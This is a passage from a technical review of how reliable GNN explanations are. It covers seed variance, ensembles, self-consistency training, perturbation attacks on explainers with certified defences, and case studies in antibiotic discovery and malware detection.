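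Surplus edges can get high scores when the penalty on them is weak. SMGNN, for example, adds the average edge score, multiplied by a weight β, to the loss. In a graph with 26 edges and β = 0.01, lowering the score of one surplus edge from 1 to 0 reduces the loss by only 0.01/26, or about 0.0004, so the score can stay wherever the random starting weights put it. Lowering the score of an edge the model needs has a much larger effect on the loss, because the prediction fails without that edge. Different copies therefore tend to agree on the needed edges and disagree on the others.

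A larger β would help, but the same β applies to every graph. A β small enough for a molecule whose label depends on ten bonds allows surplus bonds in a molecule where three are enough. Developers also tend to choose β by validation accuracy, which surplus edges rarely reduce.

In their 2026 paper on the causes of self-inconsistency, Tai and colleagues reduced GSAT's β on BA-2Motifs from 1 to 0.05 because this gave higher validation accuracy. The model's predictions were then 100% accurate, but its edge scores averaged 0.74, even though the motif makes up only about 22% of the edges. The irrelevant edges must therefore have averaged at least about 0.67, even if every motif edge scored 1. These high scores are partly by design, since GSAT's penalty pulls scores towards a baseline above zero. The AUC against the known answer was still 99.3%, because the motif's edges scored even higher.

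SHD measures the disagreement between copies. It usually stands for structural Hamming distance, the number of edges on which two graphs differ. If two copies both mark the six edges of a house, and each also marks three extra edges that the other does not, their explanations differ on six edges.

### Averaging over several copies

The 2025 paper's remedy is an explanation ensemble, which averages the scores from several copies. Suppose five copies each score a nitrogen–oxygen bond at 0.95, but score a ring bond at 0.9, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2. The averages are 0.95 and 0.46, so a threshold of 0.5 removes the ring bond, which two of the five copies would have marked.

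For SMGNN, Tai and colleagues report that the ensemble cut SHD from 10.44 to 4.99 on BA-2Motifs, from 12.65 to 6.21 on Mutagenicity and from 16.06 to 8.55 on Benzene. The lower SHD is weak evidence of better explanations, because averaging five independent random errors shrinks them by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5) whether or not the explanations are good, and SHD fell by a similar factor of 1.9 to 2.1. The rise in AUC on Benzene from 84.4% to 91.4% is more informative, because it shows that the edges on which the copies agreed were closer to the known answer than the edges a typical copy marked.

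However, an averaged explanation doesn't describe any particular model. If three copies rely on the nitro group and two on the amine group, the average gives both groups middling scores, and a user of one copy learns little about that copy. This matters more to an auditor of a deployed model than to a chemist looking for patterns in the data.

The five-model ensemble also takes about five times as much computation as a single model. Tai, Zhou and colleagues, in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, add that it is incompatible with scores such as Fid−, which assume one explanation from one model. They therefore train a single model to reproduce the ensemble's consensus. That model's explanations can be tested for faithfulness in the usual way, and they still need to be, because agreement among the original models does not guarantee that the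 new model works as its explanations suggest.

### GNNExplainer and the random seed

Post-hoc explainers have the same problem. *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, 2026) tested GNNExplainer on tasks where network theory predicts which features should matter. One task was to distinguish Erdős–Rényi from Barabási–Albert random graphs, each with 300 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs the edges fall at random, so most nodes have a similar number of neighbours. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, which produces a few large hubs. The number of neighbours per node is enough to tell the two apart.

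A harder task used randomised versions of four real networks, including the internet and the US airport network. For each network, the GNN had to distinguish three kinds of graph:

- graphs with the same number of nodes and edges as the original
- graphs that also keep each node's number of neighbours
- graphs that also keep the pattern of which nodes connect to which, as measured by their numbers of neighbours

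There were 100 graphs of each kind. Each node's features were structural measures, such as its number of neighbours, the average number of neighbours those neighbours have, and how densely they connect to each other.

The GNNs classified the graphs perfectly, but the importance GNNExplainer gave to each feature varied substantially with the architecture, the number of layers, the size of the representations and the random seed. The results also often disagreed with theory. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov call the dependence on the seed particularly alarming.

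Some of this variation may reflect real differences between the GNNs. A hub has many neighbours and also tends to stand out on other measures, so the features overlap and two accurate GNNs may rely on different ones. In that case, the different importances reported by GNNExplainer would be correct.

That defence fails when the explainer is rerun on the same model. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* that GNNExplainer gave significantly different explanations from run to run, and left it out of their main experiments for this reason. GNNExplainer's mask starts from random values, so in the made-up GNN that labels both the nitro group and the isolated amine group mutagenic, different runs could mark different groups. An auditor who saw both answers would at least know that the explainer's objective does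 not determine which one to pick.

### Feeding the explanation back to the model

A self-consistency test needs only one trained model. A self-explaining GNN first scores each edge of the graph, and these scores form a mask. The tester applies the mask to the graph, runs the same model on the result and obtains a second mask. Tai and colleagues measure the difference between the two masks, for instance as the mean absolute difference between the scores. If three edges score 0.80, 0.90 and 0.20 the first time and 0.78, 0.30 and 0.20 the second time, the absolute differences are 0.02, 0.60 and 0, with a mean of about 0.21.

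Tai and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation leads to self-consistency, where "faithful" means that the model makes the same prediction from the explanation alone. The implication is more secure in the other direction. For an extractor e and a classifier g, suppose the extractor selects the same explanation again, so that e(e(G)) = e(G). Then

f(e(G)) = g(e(e(G))) = g(e(G)) = f(G),

and the prediction cannot have changed. But the prediction can stay the same while the explanation changes, for example if the model marks both nitrogen–oxygen bonds the first time and only one the second time.

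Self-consistency is therefore at least as strict as the label-based version of Fid−, provided the extractor keeps or removes each part of the graph completely. It has the same main weakness, because both tests use only one altered graph, the explanation by itself.

On data sets with known answers, the inconsistent scores belonged mostly to edges outside the known answer, while the scores of the important edges hardly changed. Such surplus edges seem to cause both self-inconsistency and the disagreement between seeds.

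### Training for self-consistency

The second score depends smoothly on the first, so training can reduce the difference between them directly. Tai and colleagues first train a self-explaining GNN in the usual way. They then freeze its encoder, the part that does the message passing, and continue training the classifier and the part that scores the edges. This second stage adds the term |M₁ − M₂| to the loss, which is lower when the second explanation matches the first.

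Tai and colleagues report that, for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, the fine-tuning cut the difference between the two explanations from 16.87% to 1.84%. Cosine similarity, which compares only the direction of two lists of numbers, rose from 99.68% to 99.98%, so by that measure the explanations would have looked almost perfectly consistent even before the fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning each copy separately also made the copies agree more. SHD fell to 3.48 on BA-2Motifs, 2.51 on Mutagenicity and 7.19 on Benzene, lower than the five-copy ensemble's on all three datasets. The AUC on Benzene rose to 90.1%, slightly below the ensemble's, and combining the two methods raised it to 92.2%.

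The method fails on GAT, a model that weights edges by attention and has no size penalty, which shows that the method depends on the penalty. The table gives results for GAT on Mutagenicity, using the label-based version of Fid−.

| Training | Average edge score | Fid− | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.887 | 0.37% | 91.7% |
| with self-consistency | 0.9999 | 0.00% | 81.8% |
| with self-consistency and a size penalty | 0.096 | 0.61% | 98.3% |

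Without a penalty, GAT learned to give nearly every edge a score of 1, so the explanation is the whole molecule. Such an explanation is perfectly stable and passes Fid−, but it doesn't show the user which edges matter. The AUC of 81.8% is also misleading, because it comes from score differences too small to see in a drawing.

SMGNN's size penalty pushes the scores of surplus edges towards 0, and GSAT's pushes them towards 0.5, while the classification loss keeps the scores of important edges near 1. If the penalty is too strong, it overrides the classification loss, and the scores of the important edges fall towards the same value as the rest.

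### Why the second explanation differs

The model computes an edge's score from the representations of its two end nodes, which depend on messages from their neighbours. Suppose part of a node's representation is the sum of its edge weights. If the node has three edges, each with weight 1, the sum is 3 on the first pass. If the first mask gives these edges scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the sum is only 1.2 on the second pass. A score based on this sum may change even though the model's parameters have not.

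This doesn't explain why some scores stay the same. Tai and colleagues propose that the model learns a stable signal for certain edges, such as a combination of atom types that always gets a high score or always a low one. Other edges have no such signal, so their scores change with their surroundings.

To test this, they measured how closely changes in an edge's score followed changes in its neighbours' scores. For SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with a weak size penalty, the correlation was higher for unimportant edges than for important ones. As the penalty grew, the important edges also became more sensitive to their surroundings. Accuracy was about 95% to 97% under weaker penalties, but fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and to 81% at β = 1, the strongest penalty they tried. At β = 1, even the motif edges were losing their stable scores. A developer who keeps raising the penalty to remove surplus edges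 will therefore eventually damage the model.

The correlations support the proposal only moderately. Neighbouring edges share an end node, so their scores are computed partly from the same numbers and would tend to change together anyway. Tai and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the signals indirectly and have no rigorous proof of the cause.

They also derive a formula for how large the total of the scores may need to be, but it is very loose. If edges without a signal score 0.4 on average, and the total must stay within its limit with a probability above 59%, the formula counts each of these edges as more than 1. Assuming that they all have the maximum score of 1 would give a tighter limit.

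### Correcting the scores afterwards

The same paper uses self-inconsistency to correct explanations without retraining. If an edge scores m on the first pass and its score changes by Δs on the second, the corrected score is

m̃ = max(0, (1 − η × Δs) × m)

where η sets the strength of the correction. The table applies this to the three bonds from the earlier example.

| Bond | First score | Second score | Δs | Corrected, η = 0.5 | Corrected, η = 1 | Corrected, η = 2 |
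|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nitrogen–oxygen | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| ring | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0 |
| nitrogen–hydrogen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The ring bond starts with the highest score. Any η above about 0.19 puts the nitrogen–oxygen bond first, but removing the ring bond from the explanation at a threshold of 0.5 takes a larger η. With η = 2, the ring bond drops below the nitrogen–hydrogen bond, which would be a mistake if the model's prediction depended on the ring bond. A surplus bond that scored 0.90 on both passes would keep that score for any η.

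Tai and colleagues tested the correction on four self-explaining models and four data sets with their main type of GNN. AUC improved in all 16 cases, by up to 3.9 percentage points, with only about 4% to 6% more computation. Fid− results were mixed. For GAT on Mutagenicity, Fid− rose from 0.37% to 1.22%, partly because the original explanation contained most of the molecule and the corrected one contained less. They therefore rely mainly on AUC, and argue that earlier work checked the known answers in these data sets against what self-explaining GNNs use.

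A more basic objection is that the correction doesn't change the original prediction, which the classifier made with the ring bond weighted at 0.90. With the score lowered to 0.36, the corrected drawing may hide a bond that contributed to that prediction. The correction is more defensible if the model then predicts again using the corrected scores. Tai and colleagues tried this after retraining the classifier for ten epochs (passes through the training data), and accuracy improved in all 16 cases. This procedure produces a slightly different model, and the new scores describe its predictions better.

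### More than two passes

Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, feed the explanation back several times. After each pass, they multiply each edge's new score by its previous score, so scores cannot rise. An edge that scores 0.9 on each of five passes ends at 0.59, and one that scores 0.5 each time ends at 0.03.

If every pass produced the same scores, this multiplication would not change the order of the edges or the AUC. Any gain in AUC must therefore come from edges whose scores change between passes.

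Cai and colleagues tested the method with GSAT on Spurious-Motif, where each motif tends to appear with a particular one of three base shapes in the training data but not in the test data. The table gives results for GIN, one type of GNN. The correlation is the probability that a training graph has the base shape that matches its motif.

| Correlation in training | AUC, one pass | AUC, repeated passes | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, repeated passes |
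|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.5% | 80.3% | 52.7% | 53.4% |
| 0.7 | 74.1% | 79.7% | 49.1% | 47.9% |
| 0.9 | 72.0% | 80.5% | 44.2% | 44.0% |

The explanations moved closer to the motif, especially when the misleading correlation was strongest, but accuracy barely changed. With another type of GNN, accuracy at the lowest correlation rose from 42.6% to 51.7%. Accuracy began to decline after too many passes, and the best number of passes was generally higher for stronger correlations.

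A GNN with 44% accuracy on a three-label task has probably learned to rely partly on the base shape. If so, an explanation of its predictions should show the base shape, and repeated passes that remove it make the explanation more plausible but less useful for finding the fault. Cai and colleagues also prove that optimal solutions to their objective are consistent across passes, but the colour code in RBGV shows that an optimal solution can still be a bad explanation.

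### Altering a few edges

The remaining form of repetition keeps the model and changes the input graph slightly. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who changes a few edges so that the GNN still predicts correctly but the explainer gives a very different explanation. The attacker needs only limited knowledge of the explainer.

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) reached the same conclusion with an attacker who has full access and uses optimisation to find the most damaging changes. The attack targeted PGExplainer, but the altered graphs also disrupted the explanations from GNNExplainer, SubgraphX and GradCAM. Changes that mislead several explainers are a greater practical concern because a user could not avoid the problem by switching explainers.

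The explanation of the altered graph may still be correct, because the GNN may have reached the same label in a different way. If an attacker adds a second pattern that is enough to produce the label, an explainer that marks the new pattern may be faithful. The attacks show that these explanations are unreliable as descriptions of a whole group of similar graphs. To prove that a particular explanation is unfaithful, a tester would also have to show that the GNN's computation stayed the same.

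### A guarantee against altered edges

Li and colleagues (2025) built a defence called XGNNCert, which guarantees that part of an explanation will survive an attack on the graph. An explainer is certifiably robust with the numbers M and λ if, after any attack that changes up to M edges, the predicted label stays the same and the explanation keeps at least λ of its original edges. The attacker may add edges, but may delete only edges outside the explanation.

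XGNNCert achieves this by voting:

1. It sorts all possible edges, including those absent from the graph, into T groups. A fixed formula assigns each edge to a group from the numbers of its two end nodes.
2. It builds T hybrid graphs. Each one contains the real edges of its own group, plus every possible edge from a fixed selection of other groups (about 30% of them by default).
3. The GNN classifies each hybrid graph, and the label with the most votes wins.
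4. The explainer runs on the hybrid graphs that received the winning label, and votes for the edges with the highest scores. The real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

Changing one real edge affects only one hybrid graph, because the filling from other groups doesn't depend on the input. An attacker who changes M edges can therefore take at most M votes from one candidate and give at most M to another, which narrows the gap between them by at most 2M.

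Suppose the winning label has 50 votes and the other has 20. After fourteen changed edges, the winning label still leads by at least 2 votes, so it is safe. The explanation has five edges, and at least two must survive. This fails only if four outside edges overtake the explanation's second-strongest edge. If that edge has 40 votes and the fourth-strongest outside edge has 27, the gap is 13, and the guarantee holds for up to six changed edges. The smaller limit applies, so this explanation is safe against six changed edges.

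On one set of synthetic graphs with house motifs, XGNNCert guaranteed that the explanation would keep at least two of the five edges in the known answer when an average of 6.2 edges were changed. Li and colleagues also ran their 2024 attack with two changed edges on five data sets. The attack changed between 48% and 84% of the explanation's edges under an earlier defence, V-InfoR, and at most 7.4% under XGNNCert.

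The guarantee comes with lower accuracy and more computation. With the default settings, 72.5% of the edges that XGNNCert marked on the house graphs were correct, compared with 74.0% for PGExplainer alone. On FC, a set of molecules, the figure was 37.3%, compared with 53.1% for PGExplainer. XGNNCert also has to run the explainer T times (70 by default). The theorem protects the explanation that XGNNCert gave before the attack, even if that explanation marked the wrong edges.

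For small graphs, the method may be robust partly because it uses so little of the input. The 16 bonds of 4-nitroaniline can belong to at most 16 of the 70 groups, so at least 54 of the 70 hybrid graphs contain no real bonds except any that happen to be in the filling. Those 54 would be the same if the molecule had no bonds, so its real bonds don't affect their votes on the label. An attacker who adds a bond can change at most one of these 54 graphs.

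### What stability says about faithfulness

A method that ignores the model can pass all of these checks. Personalised PageRank never runs the GNN, so it gives the same explanation after the GNN is retrained, and it would often mark the same nodes after small changes to the graph. Stability is valuable only when the explanation also responds to differences that matter.

Conversely, faithful explanations can disagree. In an RBGV graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes, any 40 of the red nodes guarantee the label "negative". There are about 4 × 10^15 ways to choose them, and two random choices share about 27 nodes on average, so two runs could both give perfect explanations that differ in about a third of their nodes. Averaging many such runs would give every red node a score of about 0.67. These equal scores correctly suggest that the red nodes are interchangeable, but they no longer show how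 many are needed.

Small changes to the graph above don't expose the colour code that marks the green or violet node, because the marked node changes only when the majority colour does. Feeding the explanation back doesn't expose the code when it marks the green node, because the model treats that node alone as a tie and so marks green again.

The violet node fails this check if the extractor follows the code exactly, because the code marks green when there is a tie. But the extractor would pass if it also learned to mark violet whenever violet is the only node left. Fine-tuning for self-consistency rewards this behavior, so it could make the code harder to detect without improving the explanation.

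Retraining has a better chance of exposing a code that arose by accident. If each of five copies is equally likely to use green for "negative" or for "positive", the probability that all five use the same code is 1/16. With ten labels, two copies would almost never share a code. An auditor would see accurate models that attach the same explanation to opposite labels, which surplus edges alone would not produce. The test requires access to the training data and procedure, and it fails if the provider planted the code, because the provider can plant the same one in every copy.

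The models that rely on a colour cue but give a plausible drawing of a digit as their explanation would also pass these tests. Their training rewards them for marking the digit and its surroundings regardless of the seed, and small changes elsewhere in the image should not alter what they mark. Feeding the digit back without the coloured patches may change the prediction, which Fid− would also detect, but the explanation can stay the same.

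Repetition works best for detecting surplus edges, but it detects only those whose scores vary. If every copy of a model gives the same irrelevant ring bond a high score because the bond occurs beside every nitro group in the training data, the bond will stay in the explanation whether the tester averages the scores or feeds the explanation back in. To find out whether the prediction depends on that bond, the tester has to remove it and run the model again.

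## Studies of ordinarily trained models and real applications

Most of the false explanations so far came from models that researchers had designed or trained to mislead. In their last experiment, Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, DIR and SMGNN with each model's own loss, without training them to give particular explanations. They then tested the explanations with Fid−, RFid− and EST, which checks whether the prediction changes on random subgraphs that contain the explanation. EST rejected about half or more of the explanations in seven of the ten cases where the model predicted well enough to be worth explaining.

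### Ten cases that nobody manipulated

The table gives the results in percent, averaged over several random seeds. Most of the descriptions come from a single trained copy. The table leaves out DIR's results on digits and molecules, where its accuracy was only 20% and 53.5%, respectively.

| Data and model | Accuracy | What the explanations marked | EST rejected | Fid− rejected | RFid− rejected |
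|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, GSAT | 100.0 | one red or one blue node | 59.3 | 12.0 | 6.2 |
| RBGV, DIR | 98.0 | the violet node or one blue node | 70.2 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| RBGV, SMGNN | 98.9 | the green and violet nodes, or nothing | 86.8 | 54.1 | 77.6 |
| Digits, GSAT | 94.7 | the digit and some background | 2.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Digits, SMGNN | 86.8 | background | 99.5 | 68.9 | 95.5 |
| Molecules, GSAT | 80.6 | atoms such as carbon and nitrogen | 64.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 |
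| Molecules, SMGNN | 77.9 | atoms such as carbon and hydrogen | 75.2 | 61.9 | 50.3 |
| Sentences, GSAT | 84.0 | the whole sentence | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sentences, DIR | 82.5 | punctuation and stop words | 49.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 |
| Sentences, SMGNN | 83.0 | emotional words | 4.3 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

On RBGV, GSAT marked roughly one node of whichever color, red or blue, was in the majority. These explanations look more sensible than a green node, but they still encode the label. In the copy that Azzolin and colleagues illustrate, EST rejected 58.7% of these explanations, but Fid− rejected only 0.9%, because a red node by itself is a graph with a red majority.

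One copy of SMGNN marked the green and violet nodes in graphs without a blue majority, and gave every node a score near zero in graphs with one. Theorem 1 had excluded empty explanations, but in this copy the lack of an explanation seems to have become a signal for the label. For the graphs in which this copy marked any nodes, Fid− rejected none of the explanations, EST rejected 99% and RFid− rejected 98%. RFid− removes only edges, so this copy must have used the edges somehow, unlike the ideal model, which only counts colours.

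The contrast is clearest between two models trained on the same digit images. GSAT's scores had an AUC of 82.5% against the known answer, and SMGNN's had 43.2%, which is worse than a random ranking.

However, Azzolin and colleagues had to rescale some of SMGNN's scores on digits and molecules before selecting nodes. For example, if the background patches in an image scored 0.03 and the digit's patches 0.01, rescaling would turn these scores into 1 and 0. The classifier would still receive the digit at a third of the background's strength and might recognise it. The explanation would be false with or without a code, but the model would not need one.

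The results for molecules are harder to interpret because some of the rejections may be false alarms caused by unfamiliar graphs. But there is some other evidence against these explanations. In the examples Azzolin and colleagues show, SMGNN gave the same kind of explanation for opposite labels, and each marked atom is almost uninformative on its own.

On sentences, GSAT gave every word a score close to 1 in all five copies. Its explanations were therefore whole sentences, which pass every sufficiency test but do not show which words the prediction depended on.

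DIR, which could keep only 10% of each sentence, marked the comma and full stop as its explanation for one sentiment and often marked stop words such as "the" for the other. The punctuation must be a code for the sentiment, because it is uninformative by design in this data set. The stop words might not be a code, because their BERT features may already contain the sentiment of the sentence.

The same doubt applies to SMGNN's good result. Suppose it marks "funny" in "never funny". Deleting the node for "never" does not remove its influence on the features of "funny", so the explanation can pass EST even though "never" mattered. The low rejection ratio shows that the GNN rarely needed the other nodes, but a reader could still misunderstand what information the GNN got from the marked words.

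### The effect of settings and seeds

These results don't measure how often an ordinary user would receive a false explanation, because Azzolin and colleagues tuned the settings to favour short explanations. On digits, they made SMGNN's two penalties 100 times as strong as in their standard training, and its accuracy fell from 89.9% to 86.8%. On RBGV, they had DIR keep 1% of each graph instead of 50% to see whether it would put the label into a tiny subgraph. It did, and its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

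Developers may well choose similar settings, since short explanations are easier to read and the loss of accuracy is small. But the results for GSAT are better evidence about normal use, because it used the standard training settings on all four data sets. Digits was the only data set on which GSAT clearly gave explanations that were both sufficient and informative.

The results also varied between copies. Fid−'s rejection ratio for SMGNN on RBGV had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, so the test must have rejected most explanations from some copies and very few from others. In the sentence experiments, Azzolin and colleagues dropped one SMGNN copy whose scores had all fallen to zero and one DIR copy that predicted much less accurately. A developer who trains a model only once could get either kind of copy.

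### Comparing explanations with random subgraphs

Three years earlier, researchers had found poor explanations in ordinarily trained models. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* tested GISST, which scores edges under a size penalty, and several models that compare the input with learned prototypes (typical examples or parts of examples). For each explanation, the study also scored a random subgraph of the same size.

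The table shows some of the results. Fid− here is the share of graphs whose prediction changes from right to wrong or wrong to right when the model receives only the subgraph. Lower values are better. BBBP contains molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, and BAMultiShapes contains synthetic graphs with planted motifs.

| Model and data set | Accuracy | Fid− of the explanation | Fid− of a random subgraph |
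|---|---|---|---|
| PIGNN+P, BBBP | 86% | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| GISST, BBBP | 87% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| PIGNN+P, BA-2Motifs | 100% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| PIGNN+P, BAMultiShapes | 96% | 0.54 | 0.54 |

PIGNN+P's explanations did much better than random subgraphs on BBBP but worse on BA-2Motifs, where its predictions were perfect. Removing the explanations from the BA-2Motifs graphs almost never affected whether the prediction was right (Fid+ of 0.01), while removing a random subgraph affected it half the time.

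The baseline also showed that one perfect score was misleading. The model ProtGNN had an unfaithfulness of 0.00 on the original MUTAG set, but random subgraphs also scored 0.00, because the model's output hardly changed whichever part of the molecule it received.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and some are very imprecise. For example, the MUTAG test set contained only about 19 molecules.

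The paper suggests a cause unrelated to codes, which is that a model's reasoning can't be translated exactly into a drawing of a graph. A prototype model may really base its prediction on similarity to a prototype, but the user sees nodes and edges. The drawing could then misrepresent the model's reasoning even if that reasoning is sound.

### A benchmark without known answers

Nerini and colleagues also use a random baseline, but for post-hoc explainers. Their main measure of faithfulness, pertinence, compares removing a graph's edges in the explainer's order, most important first, with removing them in random order. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the model's output more than the random order has.

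Suppose the model's output after each of five removals is 0.90, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 in the explainer's order, and 0.93, 0.90, 0.80, 0.45 and 0.60 in a random order. The explainer's order gives a lower output at four of the five steps, so its pertinence is 0.8. The full score averages over many random orders. Both graphs have lost the same number of edges at each step, which should partly cancel the effect of unfamiliar input.

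The measure treats ties as failures, so an explainer can score below 0.5 without being worse than random. A model that needs either a nitro or an amine group would cause many ties, because removing one group's bonds changes nothing while the other group remains.

Nerini and colleagues tested eight explainers on ten tasks and generated about two million explanations. The table gives the pertinence of the edge rankings from three of the explainers. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input.

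| Task | Input×Gradient | GNNExplainer | GraphMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| labelling nodes | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| predicting a number for each node | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| labelling edges | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| predicting a number for each edge | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

GNNExplainer's edge rankings were little better than random, although it did well on node features when labelling nodes (0.90). Nerini and colleagues attribute the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to their lack of access to the model's internals. But GNNExplainer uses the model's gradients to adjust its mask, so this cannot be the whole reason. GNNExplainer's objective may matter more, since it searches for edges that are sufficient to produce the prediction, while pertinence rewards edges whose removal lowers the output.

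Even the best explanations needed many edges. In node classification, an average of 38 edges chosen by Input×Gradient had to be removed to change the prediction, with the count capped at 100. A drawing of five or ten edges would therefore often leave out much of what supported the prediction.

GNNExplainer's stability for edges was between 0.96 and 0.99, where 1 means identical scores on repeated runs. This can be consistent with the large differences between runs that other researchers found, because the measure compares scores rather than rankings. If three edges score 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 on one run and 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 on the next, stability is about 0.98, even though the ranking has reversed and an explanation that shows only the top edge would show a different one.

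The benchmark covers predictions about nodes and edges but not whole graphs, so its ranking may not hold for molecules. It leaves out PGExplainer and SubgraphX because it includes only explainers that handle all the tasks, score both edges and features, and have an explicit open-source licence. Nerini and colleagues advise developers to check pertinence again on their own data, using at least 50 to 100 predictions for a first assessment.

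All these measures concern the model, and Nerini and colleagues leave validation against domain knowledge to future work.

### Antibiotics found with the help of explanations

In drug discovery, the evidence comes from the laboratory. Wong and colleagues used GNNs to search for new antibiotics in a 2024 *Nature* paper. They measured the antibiotic activity and human toxicity of 39,312 compounds and used ensembles of GNNs to predict both properties for 12,076,365 compounds, according to the review *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research*.

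They then explained the predictions with substructures found through Monte Carlo tree search, which SubgraphX also uses. According to another review, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, this led them to a new structural class of compounds that acts against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. The compounds also worked in infected mice.

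The experiments on bacteria and mice are strong evidence that the method found something useful, but they test the compounds, not the explanation of the GNN. Suppose the GNN responds to a chlorine atom, but the search marks the ring beside it, and nearly every compound in the collection with this ring also has the chlorine. Chemists who selected compounds for the ring would still get working antibiotics, even though the explanation was false. They could test the explanation by removing the chlorine from the graph and rerunning the GNN, which takes seconds. Making and testing the altered compound would instead show whether the chlorine affects the compound's activity against the bacteria.

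*Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* overstates the results when it concludes that they proved that models in drug discovery can achieve good interpretability. The other review contrasts the work with the earlier discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that researchers found with a deep learning model that offered no such explanation. The halicin discovery shows that success in the laboratory does not require any explanation, let alone a faithful one.

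The substructures may still have been valuable, because chemists can do more with a class of related compounds than with a list of unrelated candidates, even if the GNN partly used something else. Researchers could measure the benefit by selecting some compounds by predicted activity alone and an equal number by predicted activity plus the explanation, then comparing how many in each group kill bacteria. But marking a substructure does not explain how the compound harms the bacteria.

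### Explaining malware detection

In malware detection, researchers have checked explanations mostly against the model. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, represented each program as a control flow graph, in which nodes are blocks of machine instructions and edges show which block can run after which. Their GNN classified programs as malicious or benign with 94.7% accuracy, and they used five explainers to score the edges.

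To test the explanations, the researchers kept between 5% and 95% of the edges and measured how often the GNN still classified the program correctly. The three gradient-based methods did best, followed by PGExplainer and then GNNExplainer. This agrees with Nerini and colleagues' finding that simple gradient methods can beat explainers designed for graphs.

The accuracy figures can be misleading because 2,146 of the 2,656 programs (81%) were malicious. If the GNN called every small fragment malicious, even worthless explanations would reach an accuracy of about 81%.

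How edges were selected also made a large difference. Taking the highest-scoring edges often produces disconnected fragments, so Shokouhinejad and colleagues start with the highest-scoring edge and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that touches those already selected. With the same GNNExplainer scores, this nearly doubled the accuracy when they kept less than 90% of the edges.

They point out that the GNN had been trained on connected graphs and might handle fragments badly. The improvement may therefore come from more familiar input rather than from a better account of what the GNN used. Connected explanations can also mislead. If the GNN relied on two distant parts of a program, such as code that encrypts files and code that contacts a server, the method would have to include everything on a path between them or leave one of them out.

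The paper's measure of consistency is less informative than its name suggests. For each program, the researchers made 20 altered versions by removing a few nodes or edges (about 17 edges from a graph with 1,000, if the formula uses natural logarithms). They kept the versions with the same prediction and a similar internal representation, explained each one, and calculated the range of the Fid+ and Fid− scores.

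This shows only whether the quality score stays the same, and the explanation can change even when the score doesn't. Suppose the explainer marks the encryption code in the original program and the server code in an altered version, and Fid− is 0.10 both times. The range is zero, so the explainer looks perfectly consistent even though the two explanations are unrelated. Comparing the marked edges directly would reveal the difference.

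Accuracy, fidelity and consistency are all measured by running the GNN, so none of them shows whether the marked code does anything malicious. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025) describes follow-up work that matches the patterns in explanations with known prototypes. This can show an analyst what the marked code resembles, but it isn't evidence that the GNN relied on that code, since an explainer could mark a well-known malicious pattern while the GNN responded to something else in the same program.

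### What expert judgement can test

An expert can judge whether a marked piece of code is dangerous or whether a substructure makes chemical sense. But if the expert cannot test the model, this judgement measures only the explanation's plausibility. Experts would probably have approved of the drawings of digits that hid a colour cue.

Experts may also receive explanations in a form that the researchers did not test. Nerini and colleagues' software can turn the highest scores into sentences, for example that a bank denied a loan mainly because of the applicant's debts, but they note that their benchmark did not evaluate this function. A fluent sentence may suggest more certainty than the scores support, particularly if several other features scored almost as high.

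In *GRAFT*, Sahoo and Mishra (2026) also put explanations into words, but first tested whether their method could find a known fault. They added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes with a chosen label in a graph and 5% of the others. They then trained a GNN and used gradients from ten varied nodes to rank the features that mattered most for each label. The artificial feature ranked first in 9 of 11 combinations of data set and GNN, and in the top three in the other two.

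This is a sensible test for an auditing tool, but a method that ignores the GNN could also pass it. In data where each feature records whether a word occurs, few words appear in 95% of the nodes with a given label, so counting how often each feature occurs would put the artificial feature near the top. A stricter test would explain two GNNs on the same graph when only one GNN had learned to use the feature. Counting would give the same answer for both, while a faithful explanation should rank the feature highly only for the GNN that uses it.

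Sahoo and Mishra use a language model to turn the top 15 features into a rule, and propose a protocol in which people rate the rules for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. A subject expert can judge whether a rule fits the label, but cannot tell from the rule alone whether the GNN follows it. A task with a checkable answer would test faithfulness better. For example, researchers could give chemists explanations of two GNNs, one that detects nitro groups and one that counts carbon atoms, and ask them to predict how each will classify a new molecule.
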